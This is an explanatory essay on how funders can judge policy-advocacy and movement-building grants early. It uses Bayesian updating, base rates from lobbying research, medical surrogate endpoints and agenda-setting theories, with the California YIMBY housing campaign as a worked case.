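# How to judge grants for policy movements before their results are known

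## What these grants are and why they must be judged early

A movement-building grant is meant to create the organisations, leaders, coalitions and public support that later policy change depends on. Foundations and wealthy donors have made such grants for health care reform, tobacco control, housing and many other causes. The money pays for staff, research, organising and publicity. The law the donor hopes for may take ten years to pass, or may never pass. The grant runs out long before then, so the donor must decide whether to give again without knowing if the effort will succeed.

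Donors accept these odds partly because governments spend so much more than they do. For example, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* that the US government alone spent more on global health aid than almost all foundations and charities combined, so a small percentage change in public spending could justify a very large gift. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving.

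That funder calls its approach hits-based giving. It funds many grants that will probably fail because it expects a few very large successes to justify the whole. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, and the funder regards them as equally promising. In a 2016 post, Open Philanthropy said it was open to work more than 90% likely to fail. When a funder expects nine in ten grants to fail, a grant's lack of success so far is weak evidence against it.

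We can be less sure than the arithmetic implies that successful policy grants make up for the failed ones. The 2016 post relied on famous successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias, the distortion from looking only at winners, in a footnote and left open how many projects had failed for each success. In 2013, Karnofsky had looked for systematic work on the returns to policy philanthropy and found none, as reported in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner knew of none either, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Frank Baumgartner on 05/03/13* (2013).

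### Service grants, single bills and movements

A movement-building grant produces no daily count of results and has no set date by which the funder can tell whether it worked. A grant to a food bank, by contrast, gives the funder something to count from the first week, and a grant to lobby for one bill can be judged by whether the bill passes. The Philanthropy Roundtable (2022), an association of US donors, covers fast campaigns planned over weeks or months in their own chapter of its guide to policy giving, apart from slow support for intellectual movements.

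In the US, private foundations may not lobby or earmark money for lobbying, but they may support public charities that lobby (Bainum Family Foundation, 2020). A private foundation that wants new laws therefore tends to back an organisation and let it choose its own bills. It cannot then sensibly judge the organisation by whether one bill passes.

Even well-funded lobbying usually fails, at least at first. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between winners and losers. The study covered only four years, and the book reports change on significantly more issues after four years than after two, a finding the Progressive Policy Institute highlighted. A funder who judges campaigns after two years will therefore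 count some slow successes as failures.

### From money to final outcome

Money first buys outputs, the things a grantee produces, such as a report, a meeting or a draft bill. Outputs may lead to interim outcomes, which are changes in other people or institutions, such as a legislator agreeing to sponsor the bill or an opponent dropping out. If enough of these accumulate, a law may pass. Officials must then enforce it. The final outcome, which comes only after that, is the change in people's lives or in risk that the policy was meant to achieve.

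California housing is a simple example. In 2017 the activist Brian Hanlon proposed a state law to allow apartment buildings near public transport stops regardless of local zoning, and started an organisation, California YIMBY ("yes in my back yard"), to promote it. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for the new group in April 2018, and by 2021 it had recommended four general support grants worth $5.45 million. Its ultimate aim was to get more homes built. In *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy roughly valued each extra home in coastal California at a few hundred thousand dollars of social benefit, so even a very small improvement in the state's chances of building more would justify the grant.

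| Link | What happened | Time after the April 2018 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A second bill, SB 50, follows the failed SB 827 | About 1 year |
| Interim outcome | Smaller housing laws advance; later, construction unions drop their opposition | About 2 to 7 years |
| Law | The governor signs SB 79 in October 2025 | 7½ years |
| Enforcement | The law takes effect in July 2026; penalties for defiant cities start in January 2027 | 8 to 9 years |
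| Final outcome | Developers propose the first buildings; some areas may wait until about 2030 | 8 to 12 years or more |

These delays come from one campaign, and general averages for each link do not seem to exist, but the total time is not unusual. Karnofsky noted in 2013 that many claimed successes of policy philanthropy were slow and diffuse, sometimes taking ten years or more. Participants in a meeting recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013) gave a range of five years to several decades, "if at all", for a group of cases.

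A funder who looked only at whether the law had passed would have seen two defeats by January 2020, when SB 50 failed on the Senate floor. Open Philanthropy gave more money the next year. California YIMBY's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Housing Legislation* says the first defeat drew activists across the country to state-level reform, and that a series of smaller laws allowed the third bill to be simpler. California YIMBY had campaigned for the bill and published this account on the day it was signed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) confirms that the third bill succeeded after two had failed, but this doesn't show how much the grants contributed. GrowSF's *California Passes Historic Transit-Housing Bill* (2025) attributes crucial late momentum to the state's construction unions, which withdrew their opposition in exchange for a union labour requirement on taller buildings.

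Even after the law was signed, its effect remained unsettled. Cities may exempt some areas or exclude sites for several years, subject to state review, according to ABAG (2026), the association of San Francisco Bay Area governments. The National Law Review reported that Los Angeles has sought to delay the law at many sites until about 2030. In September 2026, more than eight years after the first grant, the law had produced mostly plans. *Santa Monica Approves Second SB 79 Housing Development* (Hall, 2026), published that month, described plans for a 32-unit building, the second project in that city under the law.

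### Teles and Schmitt: evaluation as trained judgment

In 2011 Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at a large foundation, argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) that the evaluation tools developed for service programmes are almost useless for advocacy. Their reasons still shape how funders talk about evaluating advocacy.

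Teles and Schmitt began with two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law for carbon emissions. Both lasted a decade or more, built broad coalitions and won over parts of business. Health reform became law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly "dumb luck". They described politics as nonlinear, meaning that a cause can make little progress for decades and then move within months, so a funder in a quiet year cannot know whether a breakthrough is near.

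Interim goals are a poor guide for the same reason. A state ballot measure may pass because of chance local circumstances. A modest reform can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and it can exhaust the volunteers who wanted more. An early success can also mobilize opponents.

A tactic that worked in the last campaign may fail in the next, because it becomes overused or opponents learn to counter it, so a list of best practices becomes outdated. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support, but became nearly useless when everybody did it. Lawsuits by public interest groups were a powerful new tactic in the 1970s, until their targets built legal organisations of their own.

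It is also hard to tell how much credit each group deserves. Health reform drew on many years of academic research, coalition-building, media work and general political organising, and some of the groups that helped were not working on health. Every group has a reason to overstate its part. Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating a single project is almost impossible, and that evaluation is a craft of trained judgment. They compared the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who weighs official reports and the accounts of trusted insiders and known liars against one another, and relies on years of familiarity with the place.

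They concluded that funders should support a range of efforts and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, including whether reforms survive after they pass. They also concluded that funders should evaluate organisations more than campaigns, asking whether a group can understand a changing situation, recruit good people and change course. People who work in a field usually know which of their peers policymakers take seriously, though rivals may judge each other too harshly and friends too kindly.

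The advice about portfolios is sound but of limited help to a funder who must soon decide whether to renew a grant. Averaging removes luck only over many grants and many years, and a funder cannot use it to decide which grantee to keep. Judging organisations is more useful early on, because their quality is visible before any law passes. But Teles and Schmitt supported this advice with examples of groups they admired, and did not test whether groups rated highly in one year win more in later years. An insider who knows an organisation well enough to judge it may also be too close to be impartial. In a 2016 post, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its programme officers were sometimes friends with the people best placed to be their advisers and grantees.

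### The evaluators' reply

Professional evaluators replied within weeks, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review published their comments with a response from Teles and Schmitt. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluation can "rarely" establish exactly who made a change happen. But Devlin-Foltz argued that evaluators can still help people learn by getting advocates to write down how they think change will come, then returning to find out which assumption was wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation objected that the article had ignored a decade of published methods and case studies. Lisa Ranghelli described a project that had assessed sets of organisations in 13 states over five years and checked advocates' claims with policymakers, peers and the media.

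Teles and Schmitt were not fully persuaded. One planning tool listed 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts from which users could choose freely, and they argued that users should admit this choice was a matter of judgment. They also complained that most of the new tools tracked progress, such as rising public awareness, and paid too little attention to growing opposition.

The two camps disagreed less than it may seem. Neither thought a formula could apportion credit, and both wanted advocates to examine their own assumptions. The evaluators' approach had one practical advantage, because other people can inspect a written assumption and the later check on it, but they cannot inspect an expert's feel for politics. In a later literature review, *Assessing Philanthropy's Role in Policy Change*, Martin (2021) combined the two positions, arguing that funders should expect failure in advocacy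 but still track intermediate markers.

In 2023 Teles and Schmitt looked back on the article in *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consultancy Firetail. The title comes from Teles, who had meant the article to help grantees resist pointless demands for proof. Schmitt thought the field had since absorbed much of the argument and that funders were moving from short-term goals towards building institutions. Teles denied being "a complete measurement nihilist" and approved of groups measuring things to improve their work, but worried that such measurement becomes an audit once the donor starts looking at it. Teles also warned that people nearly always read too much into political victories, since a bad strategy can win when the moment happens to be right.

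### Four purposes, four kinds of evidence

Part of the disagreement came from treating early evaluation as one task. A funder may evaluate a grant early to decide whether to renew it, to decide whether to stop it, to learn from it, or to account for it to other people. Evidence that serves one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

Renewal is a decision about the next grant, so the useful evidence is how good the organisation is now, what opportunities it can expect, and whether other funders would pay anyway. Credit for the last campaign matters only as far as it bears on these. In California in 2021, the two lost bills mattered less than whether the group had become credible with legislators. Coefficient Giving now says it increased its support because of that credibility, although it wrote this after the win.

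The absence of a law is not enough reason to stop funding a campaign, because most campaigns, good or bad, have no law to show after a few years. A funder needs signs that would be unlikely in a healthy effort: able staff leave and nobody good replaces them, allies stop returning calls, the group repeats a tactic its opponents have already learned to beat, or the work is doing harm. Stopping by mistake does serious damage if the organisation cannot be rebuilt when an opportunity comes. But patience also needs a limit, because a funder can excuse any failure for decades by calling the cause dormant. The safest course is to write down in advance what would end the funding.

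The most useful material for learning is often the most embarrassing. In the Firetail interview, Schmitt advised evaluating "things you actually want to know about", which may have nothing to do with whether the grant was good. A funder might want to know why a likely sponsor refused, or which assumption about the opposition was wrong. Grantees will answer such questions frankly only if the answers don't immediately decide their budget, which is a reason to keep this kind of evaluation separate from the renewal decision.

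Boards, other donors and the public cannot share a programme officer's feel for the politics and have little reason to trust it. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Policy Influence* (2020) found that winning board support was a common difficulty for foundations in policy work, and that most had had mixed success or were unsure how effective they had been. Open Philanthropy's 2016 post proposed a modest standard for openness, under which a reader should be able to see the main arguments for and against a grant, the premises that matter most, the process the funder followed, and what to investigate in order to agree or disagree with confidence. To judge the grant later, outsiders also need records made at the time, such as dated forecasts and the original reasons, because a funder who already knows the result can easily write a persuasive story about it.

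## How much an early sign should change the estimate

Suppose a funder gives a new campaign a 5% chance of winning the law it wants. Two years later, a legislative committee holds a hearing on the bill. The hearing is good news, but how good depends on how often committees also hold hearings on bills that go nowhere. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the size of the change:

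posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds that the campaign will eventually succeed before we see a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after we see it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the campaign will eventually succeed than if it won't.

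Suppose, purely for illustration, that hearings occur in 60% of campaigns that later succeed and 20% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so a hearing raises the odds of success from 1:19 (a 5% chance) to 3:19 (about 14%). Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such campaigns, 50 succeed, and 30 of those get a hearing. Of the 950 that fail, 190 get one. So 30 of the 220 campaigns that get a hearing succeed, or about 14%.

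A campaign with a 14% chance of success will probably still fail. But if the estimate of the law's benefits hasn't changed, the campaign's expected value has nearly tripled, which may be reason enough for a hits-based funder to renew the grant.

The lack of a hearing is also evidence. It is found in 40% of the successes and 80% of the failures, so it halves the odds of success and lowers the chance to about 2.6%. This applies only once a hearing is due. Hardly any campaign has had one after three months, so its absence then means almost nothing.

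The 20% for failed campaigns is much harder to find out than the 60% for successful ones, because historians describe the hearings that came before famous laws but few people write about the hearings on forgotten bills. A funder who studied only winners could learn that most of them had hearings and still not know how much a hearing should raise the estimate. If half of failed campaigns also got hearings, the chance would rise from 5% to only 6%. Since both percentages are usually guesses, it is sensible to try a range of likelihood ratios. Ratios between 1.5 and 5 would put the campaign's chance between about 7% and 21%.

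### Signs that arrive together

Now suppose that newspapers cover the hearing. Newspapers often cover a hearing just because it is held, so the funder has to ask how common coverage is among campaigns that have already had one. If coverage follows 90% of hearings in successful campaigns and 85% in failed ones, the new likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the chance rises from 13.6% to 14.3%. Multiplying the odds by 3 again would raise the chance to 32%, but that would be right only if coverage were as informative as the hearing and unrelated to it.

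A lack of newspaper coverage would change the estimate more than coverage would. Coverage is missing after 10% of hearings in the successful campaigns and 15% in the failed ones, so its absence would lower the chance of success to about 9.5%. If a grantee reports a hearing, the articles about it, the social media posts about the articles and a rise in website visits that week, these together amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

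Choosing what to report causes a similar problem. A grantee might watch ten unrelated signs, each as informative as the hearing, and tell the funder about one that occurred. Almost every successful campaign will have at least one of the ten, but so will 89% of the failures. Learning only that at least one sign occurred should therefore raise the funder's estimate from 5% to less than 6%. The funder and grantee can avoid this problem by agreeing on the list beforehand and having the grantee report on all of it.

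### Base rates of policy change

The 5% also needs a basis, and a common starting point is a base rate, the share of comparable efforts that succeeded. For US federal policy, the best source is *Lobbying and Policy Change*, because Baumgartner and colleagues drew their issues at random instead of picking well-known fights. Between 1999 and 2002, they selected organisations from federal lobbying disclosures, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had worked on most recently.

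After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. Significant change usually meant that the advocates of change got most or all of what they wanted. These figures count issues rather than campaigns. When nothing changed, the defenders of the existing policy had won. On 22 issues, several groups wanted different changes, so some could lose even if policy changed.

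The Progressive Policy Institute suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half the issues. That is plausible. Ten of the 68 issues still unchanged after two years changed in the next two, a rate of about 15%. If that rate had continued, 63% of the issues would have changed within ten years. But the rate had roughly halved from 31% in the first two years, and if it had kept halving every two years, only 48% would have changed. Baumgartner and colleagues doubted the suggestion. They thought many of the challenges would fail, since many of the issues were on the edge of the agenda and showed no sign of getting onto it.

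On 67 of the issues, advocates had already been active for at least two years when the study began, so the four-year results for those issues leave out the campaigns' early years. Every issue had at least one organisation with its own lobbyist working on it, and a few, such as the farm bill, were laws that Congress had to revisit on a schedule. A movement-building grant may begin before there is a bill, a lobbyist or a deadline. The 28% of issues with significant change after four years is therefore probably too high a starting point for a new and ambitious federal law, though we can't tell from the study by how much. The figure is an even weaker guide to state laws, which the study did not sample, and to court cases and narrow agency rules, which it probably undercounted.

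The book is useful for more than the starting figure, because it followed failures as well as successes. Its counts allow rough likelihood ratios for significant change within four years:

| Sign | Among 27 issues with significant change | Among the 71 others | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president's administration pushes for change | 8 | 4 | 5.3 |
| High or very high media and government attention | 14 | 20 | 1.8 |
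| The administration defends existing policy | 3 | 15 | 0.5 |

The administration's support was a strong sign of change, and public attention was a weak one. All the ratios are imprecise, since the administration pushed for change on only 12 issues, and the link between attention and change was not statistically significant. The signs also overlap, because three of the four issues that had very high attention and changed significantly were major presidential initiatives. A funder who multiplied 5.3 by 1.8 would therefore be partly counting the president's support twice. Baumgartner and colleagues also pointed out that journalists and officials may focus on an issue because change is already likely. In that case, attention can still help a funder predict change, but paying for more attention would not make change more likely.

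### What a run of failures proves

When successes are rare, judging grants by counting wins instead of early signs takes a very long time. If each grant independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 grants all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%. If each has a 1% chance of success, that chance rises to 82%.

Suppose the funder wants to know which of these two programmes it is running. If successes are equally large, one programme is five times as valuable as the other. The chance of 20 failures in a row is 82% under the worse programme and 36% under the better one, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3. If the funder first thought the two equally likely, the chance that it is running the worse one is now about 70%. A ratio of 10 would require 56 failures in a row. Even a programme in which 14% of grants succeed would produce no successes in 20 grants about 5% of the time.

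Exactly one success in 20 grants favours the better programme by about 2.3 to 1, which is enough to reverse the conclusion a funder would draw from no successes. If that success depended on a close vote or a lucky election, so does the funder's opinion of the whole programme.

Real portfolios are usually less informative than this. Grants that depend on the same election tend to fail together, so 20 failures may provide only about as much information as three or four independent ones. Many grants also haven't had time to succeed. If only a fifth of eventual wins arrive within four years, the chance of seeing no wins among 20 grants in that time is 82% in the better programme and 96% in the worse. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, so the lack of wins is very weak evidence.

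So a funder who must decide within a few years has to rely mostly on interim outcomes. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial would take a decade to count deaths, and they have spent longer studying how early measures can mislead.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, such as the size of a tumour in place of survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for one. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the final outcome. In symbols, with *Y* for the outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *W* for the treatment:

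P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

If a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart, tumour size fails the test, because two patients with equally small tumours would have different prospects depending on whether they took the drug. Few surrogates can be shown to pass. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, treats Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

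Relying on a bad surrogate can lead to deaths. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack go with a higher risk of death, so suppressing them seemed reasonable. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether this prevented sudden deaths. It gave 1,498 patients encainide, flecainide or a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. The drugs suppressed the extra beats. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths among patients taking the drugs than among those on placebo, and doctors stopped the treatment. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

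More often, a surrogate is merely uninformative about the treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with no detectable cancer left by the time of surgery had less than half the others' risk of relapse or death at any given time. But across trials, a treatment's effect on how often cancers disappeared explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

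Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen:

- The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as a toxic drug does.
- Something else, such as a mild form of the disease, may improve both the surrogate and the outcome.
- People may react to the surrogate. Doctors who see that some cancer remains may treat that patient more aggressively, and this can cancel the advantage of the treatment that looked better.

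Surrogates can also become less reliable. In ten early trials in advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. By then, doctors had more effective drugs to give after the disease had worsened.

Some surrogates do predict the final outcome. In one type of early breast cancer, time without disease predicted treatment effects on survival well across eight trials with 21,480 patients, and using it could cut the wait for results from about 13 years to six. Researchers could rely on it because they had measured both the surrogate and the final outcome in many randomised trials. No policy funder has comparable evidence linking hearings or sponsors to final results.

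### The surrogate index

Economists have tried to predict final outcomes better by combining several early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and shows how a programme changed the early measures. The second records people's early measures and final outcomes, but not whether they took part in any programme. It shows how much weight to give each early measure as a predictor.

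Suppose a cut in class size raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, each maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher graduation rate, and each reading point with one of 0.25. The predicted effect on graduation is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.25), or 2.5 percentage points.

This works under three assumptions. The experiment must give a fair comparison, as random assignment does. The early measures must satisfy Prentice's criterion, meaning that the programme affects the final outcome only through them. And a given set of early results must predict the same final outcome in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues call these assumptions unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability, and prove that no one can test whether all three hold using only the two sets of data.

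One test of the method used a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme had assigned people at random and researchers had followed them for nine years, so the prediction could be checked against the measured effect. Training raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The method predicted 6.1 points from only the first 18 months of Riverside's results, with weights from three other California sites.

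A simple average of the effect over that first year and a half would have given 11.7, nearly twice the true figure, because the gains later faded. An index built on just the first three months gave 1.1.

This result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, the range was from a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 19.4. The economists propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, from which future evaluators could choose.

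### Why politics breaks these assumptions

All three assumptions are much less believable for policy campaigns than for job training. Funders choose campaigns that already look promising rather than assigning grants at random, and those campaigns might have gained sponsors without the money. A friendly election result can produce both hearings and laws, just as a milder disease can improve both a surrogate and survival. A hearing would then still be a reason to raise the estimate of success, but it would not show that the grant had made success more likely, a question covered in a later section.

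Surrogacy fails because the usual signs don't capture much of what a movement-building grant buys. An organiser trained this year may run the decisive campaign eight years from now, at another organisation. A grant can also do harm that the signs don't show. For example, a campaign might win ten new sponsors for a bill by accepting a clause that stops states from passing stricter laws. The bill becomes more likely to pass, but the people it was meant to protect may end up worse off, as with the heart drugs.

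Opponents can see the same signs as the funder. A bill that suddenly looks likely to pass gives an industry a reason to hire lobbyists, which may erase some of the advantage the sign indicated. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that the more resources one side of an issue had, the more the other side tended to have (a correlation of about 0.4). Baumgartner and colleagues explained that large coalitions form when a strong opponent makes them necessary.

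Comparability fails because the rules and habits of politics change. A hearing in one Congress may not mean what it meant 20 years earlier, or what it means in a state legislature. The job training study had data on 13,725 people from which to estimate the weights, but a funder may know of only a few dozen comparable campaigns, most of them unfinished.

Paying grantees for an early sign can also make it weaker evidence. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where clicks may predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Similarly, a grantee whose budget depends on hearings can usually find a sympathetic committee chair to hold one. If this raised the share of failing campaigns that get hearings from 20% to 50%, and the share among successful campaigns stayed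 at 60%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2. A hearing would then raise a 5% chance of success to about 6%, instead of 14%.

Combining several signs helps somewhat if they don't simply follow from one another, because it is harder to fake them all. Signs that the grantee can't easily arrange are better still, such as an opponent giving up a position to its own disadvantage. It also helps to write down, before a sign appears, what percentage of successful campaigns and what percentage of failing ones would show it. Once a hearing has taken place, it is tempting to decide that failing campaigns hardly ever get one.

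## Signs that an issue is moving up the political agenda

Most of the signs useful to a funder concern the policy agenda, the list of problems that government officials are seriously paying attention to. Two theories from American political science explain how an issue gets onto that list, and they predict different things before a law changes.

### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon published the first theory in 1984. It describes three streams that run through politics more or less independently, as Signé recounts in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026). The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as problems they should solve. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts work on whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Now and then a crisis,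 a budget or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period in which advocates can join the streams, for example by offering a proposal they finished years earlier as a solution to a new crisis.

According to Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, at least two of the three streams must come together for an issue to get onto the agenda, and the chances are much better with all three. An evaluator should therefore look for progress in each. Signé describes measures that Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis proposed in 2016. In the problem stream, they looked for a sudden change in a social statistic, a shocking event or evidence that an existing policy had failed. In the policy stream, a proposal should be technically workable, affordable and in line with prevailing values. In the politics stream, it helps if the governing party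 "owns" the issue and organised opposition is limited.

Under this theory, funders have a reason to value a finished proposal even in a year when nothing else happens. But advocates can also easily excuse a failure by saying the window never opened, so the funder and grantee should agree beforehand which events would count as an open window.

Many issues reach the agenda and go no further. In 2015 Herweg and colleagues, whose work Signé reviews, divided Kingdon's process into two stages. In the agenda window, advocates connect a problem to a proposal. In the later decision window, they need votes, and party numbers and vetoes matter more. Most of the signs described below concern the agenda window, so a bill can still fail when all of them are good.

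### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium in 1993. They argued that policy usually stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly and by a lot. During the quiet periods, a small group of officials and interests has a policy monopoly, meaning it controls how people understand the issue and which institutions decide it. According to *Pathways for Change* (Stachowiak, 2013), a large change becomes possible when people start to define the issue differently, new groups get involved, or public attention rises sharply.

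Suppose an agriculture committee has handled pesticide rules for decades as a matter of crop yields. An evaluator who believed this theory would check whether newspapers had started describing pesticides as a danger to children, whether doctors' groups had started testifying, and whether a health committee had claimed jurisdiction over the issue. A steady rise in the number of supporters would matter less. Stachowiak cautions that these conditions make large change possible but do not predict or guarantee it.

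The theories are compatible, but they point funders to different work. A funder guided by Kingdon would ask whether a good proposal is ready, while one guided by Baumgartner and Jones would ask who controls the issue and whether their control is weakening. Both theories imply that funders should not expect a smooth upward trend.

### Media coverage

Media coverage is usually the furthest from a decision of the common indicators. Evaluators search a news database, count the stories and sometimes code how each one describes the issue. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) compared front-page stories in the *New York Times* with congressional hearings on the same topics from 1996 to 2006. More coverage led to more hearings, and each extra story had a larger effect during a "media storm", a sudden surge in coverage.

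Walgrave and colleagues explain this partly by the limits of institutions. Congress can hold only so many hearings and cannot hold part of one, so it ignores weak signals. Once a few members react to a strong signal, others hurry to keep up. Forty stories in two weeks may therefore be a better sign than forty spread over a year, but a grantee's annual total of press mentions would be the same in both cases.

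Media coverage partly reflects events, so if hearings follow stories about a mine collapse, the collapse may have done more than the stories to prompt them. A simple count of articles also gives hostile and friendly ones equal weight.

### Public opinion

Most polls measure whether people support a policy. Pollsters can also measure salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, by asking them to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. An evaluator needs both measures, and needs the wording to stay the same from poll to poll, because support often falls when a question includes the policy's cost or the other side's best argument.

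Politicians may also respond to only part of what the public is discussing. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that public discussion of AI's economic side influenced legislators' attention to AI, but discussion of its ethics did not.

### Bellwether interviews

Harvard Family Research Project developed the bellwether method to learn what the people who set the policy agenda are thinking, which polls of the public don't reveal. It developed the method as part of its evaluation of the Packard Foundation's grants for universal preschool in California. A bellwether is an influential person whose job requires following many areas of policy. The project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* lists the six groups interviewed in California: policymakers, advocates, academics and think-tank staff, journalists, business representatives,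 and funders.

The evaluators choose the groups, set criteria such as party and region, and ask subject experts to nominate people who fit. Coffman and Reed say in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* that at least half should have no special connection to the issue. A preschool researcher will mention preschool whatever the advocates do, but if a business leader with no interest in education brings it up, the campaign's message has probably spread.

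The interviewer tells people the general subject but not the particular issue. In California, the people interviewed knew the conversation would be about education policy for children, but not that it would be about preschool. Interviewers first asked them to name the three issues at the top of the state's agenda, "not just issues related to children". They then asked about children's issues, and finally about preschool. They asked whether the state should adopt it, how likely that was within five years, who the main supporters and opponents were, and what might go wrong in carrying it out.

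To code the answers, evaluators record whether each person named the issue unprompted, where it came on the list, and which other issues were on it. They then check whether people repeat the advocates' arguments in later answers. Coffman and Reed give no scoring formula, so evaluators need to write rules beforehand, for example on whether "early education" counts as naming preschool. Ideally, a second person codes the same transcripts independently.

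The California evaluators interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, when they added 30 local leaders. Adding a new group can create a false trend. Suppose 8 of 40 state leaders named preschool in both years, and 13 of 30 new local leaders named it in the second. The total would rise from 20% to 30% although nothing had changed among the state leaders. Interviewing the same people again causes a different problem, because they now know what the interview is really about.

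The California case also shows that an issue can do well in bellwether interviews and still lose at the ballot. Voters rejected Proposition 82, a 2006 measure to fund preschool for all four-year-olds by taxing wealthy residents (*On The Cusp in CA*, 2016). The bellwethers did not include ordinary voters, and someone who likes preschool may dislike the tax that pays for it. Three years after the vote, Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009) judged in *Preschool for California's Children* that preschool was firmly on the state's agenda and that policymakers' support had grown from almost nothing.

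The foundation had hoped that all three- and four-year-olds would have access to preschool by 2013. The state's deadline for offering every four-year-old a place in transitional kindergarten, an extra year of public school, was autumn 2025, according to LAist. The evaluators were right that the issue was advancing, but a funder could not have predicted from its place on the political agenda how long the change would take or how much of the original goal would be met.

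### Ratings of policymakers' support

The same research group also devised a way to turn advocates' private knowledge of politicians into numbers. At least three to five advocates rate every member of a legislature or committee, either by agreeing on a score or by averaging separate ones. Coffman and Reed give these scales:

| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Support (1 to 4) | No sign of support, or opposition | Known as a champion who regularly leads on the issue |
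| Influence (1 to 4) | Meets at most one of six criteria, such as seniority or expertise | Meets five or six, or holds a leadership post |
| Confidence (1 to 3) | A guess from unreliable information | Direct contact or a trusted source |

The support scale distinguishes liking a policy from working for it. A politician who speaks well of it in private scores 2. A score of 3 requires action beyond voting, such as speaking at a hearing or lobbying colleagues. The confidence scale helps correct for politeness. Its lowest score covers a politician who claims to "love the issue" in a small meeting where saying anything else would be awkward.

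Average scores can mislead. If four junior committee members are rated 3 for support and the chair is rated 1, the average is a respectable 2.6, but the chair may never allow a vote. The scale also gives silence and active opposition the same score, so it would not show an opponent becoming more determined. Teles and Schmitt complained that evaluation tools neglect opposition in this way. A separate score for opposition would fix the problem. The greatest weakness is that the raters are often the advocates whose grant is under review.

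### Sponsors and champions

Official records list the sponsors of every bill, so they are easy to count. Coffman and Reed explain that policymaker ratings were developed partly because such counts seemed inadequate. But *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, a 2005 article on a sample of 60 proposals in Congress, concluded that trends in sponsorship were a good measure of support. Both can be right, because adding one's name to a bill requires little of a legislator. The number of sponsors in one year is therefore weak evidence of support, but a rise in sponsors for the same proposal over several Congresses is more informative, especially when the new names include members of the deciding committee or the other party.

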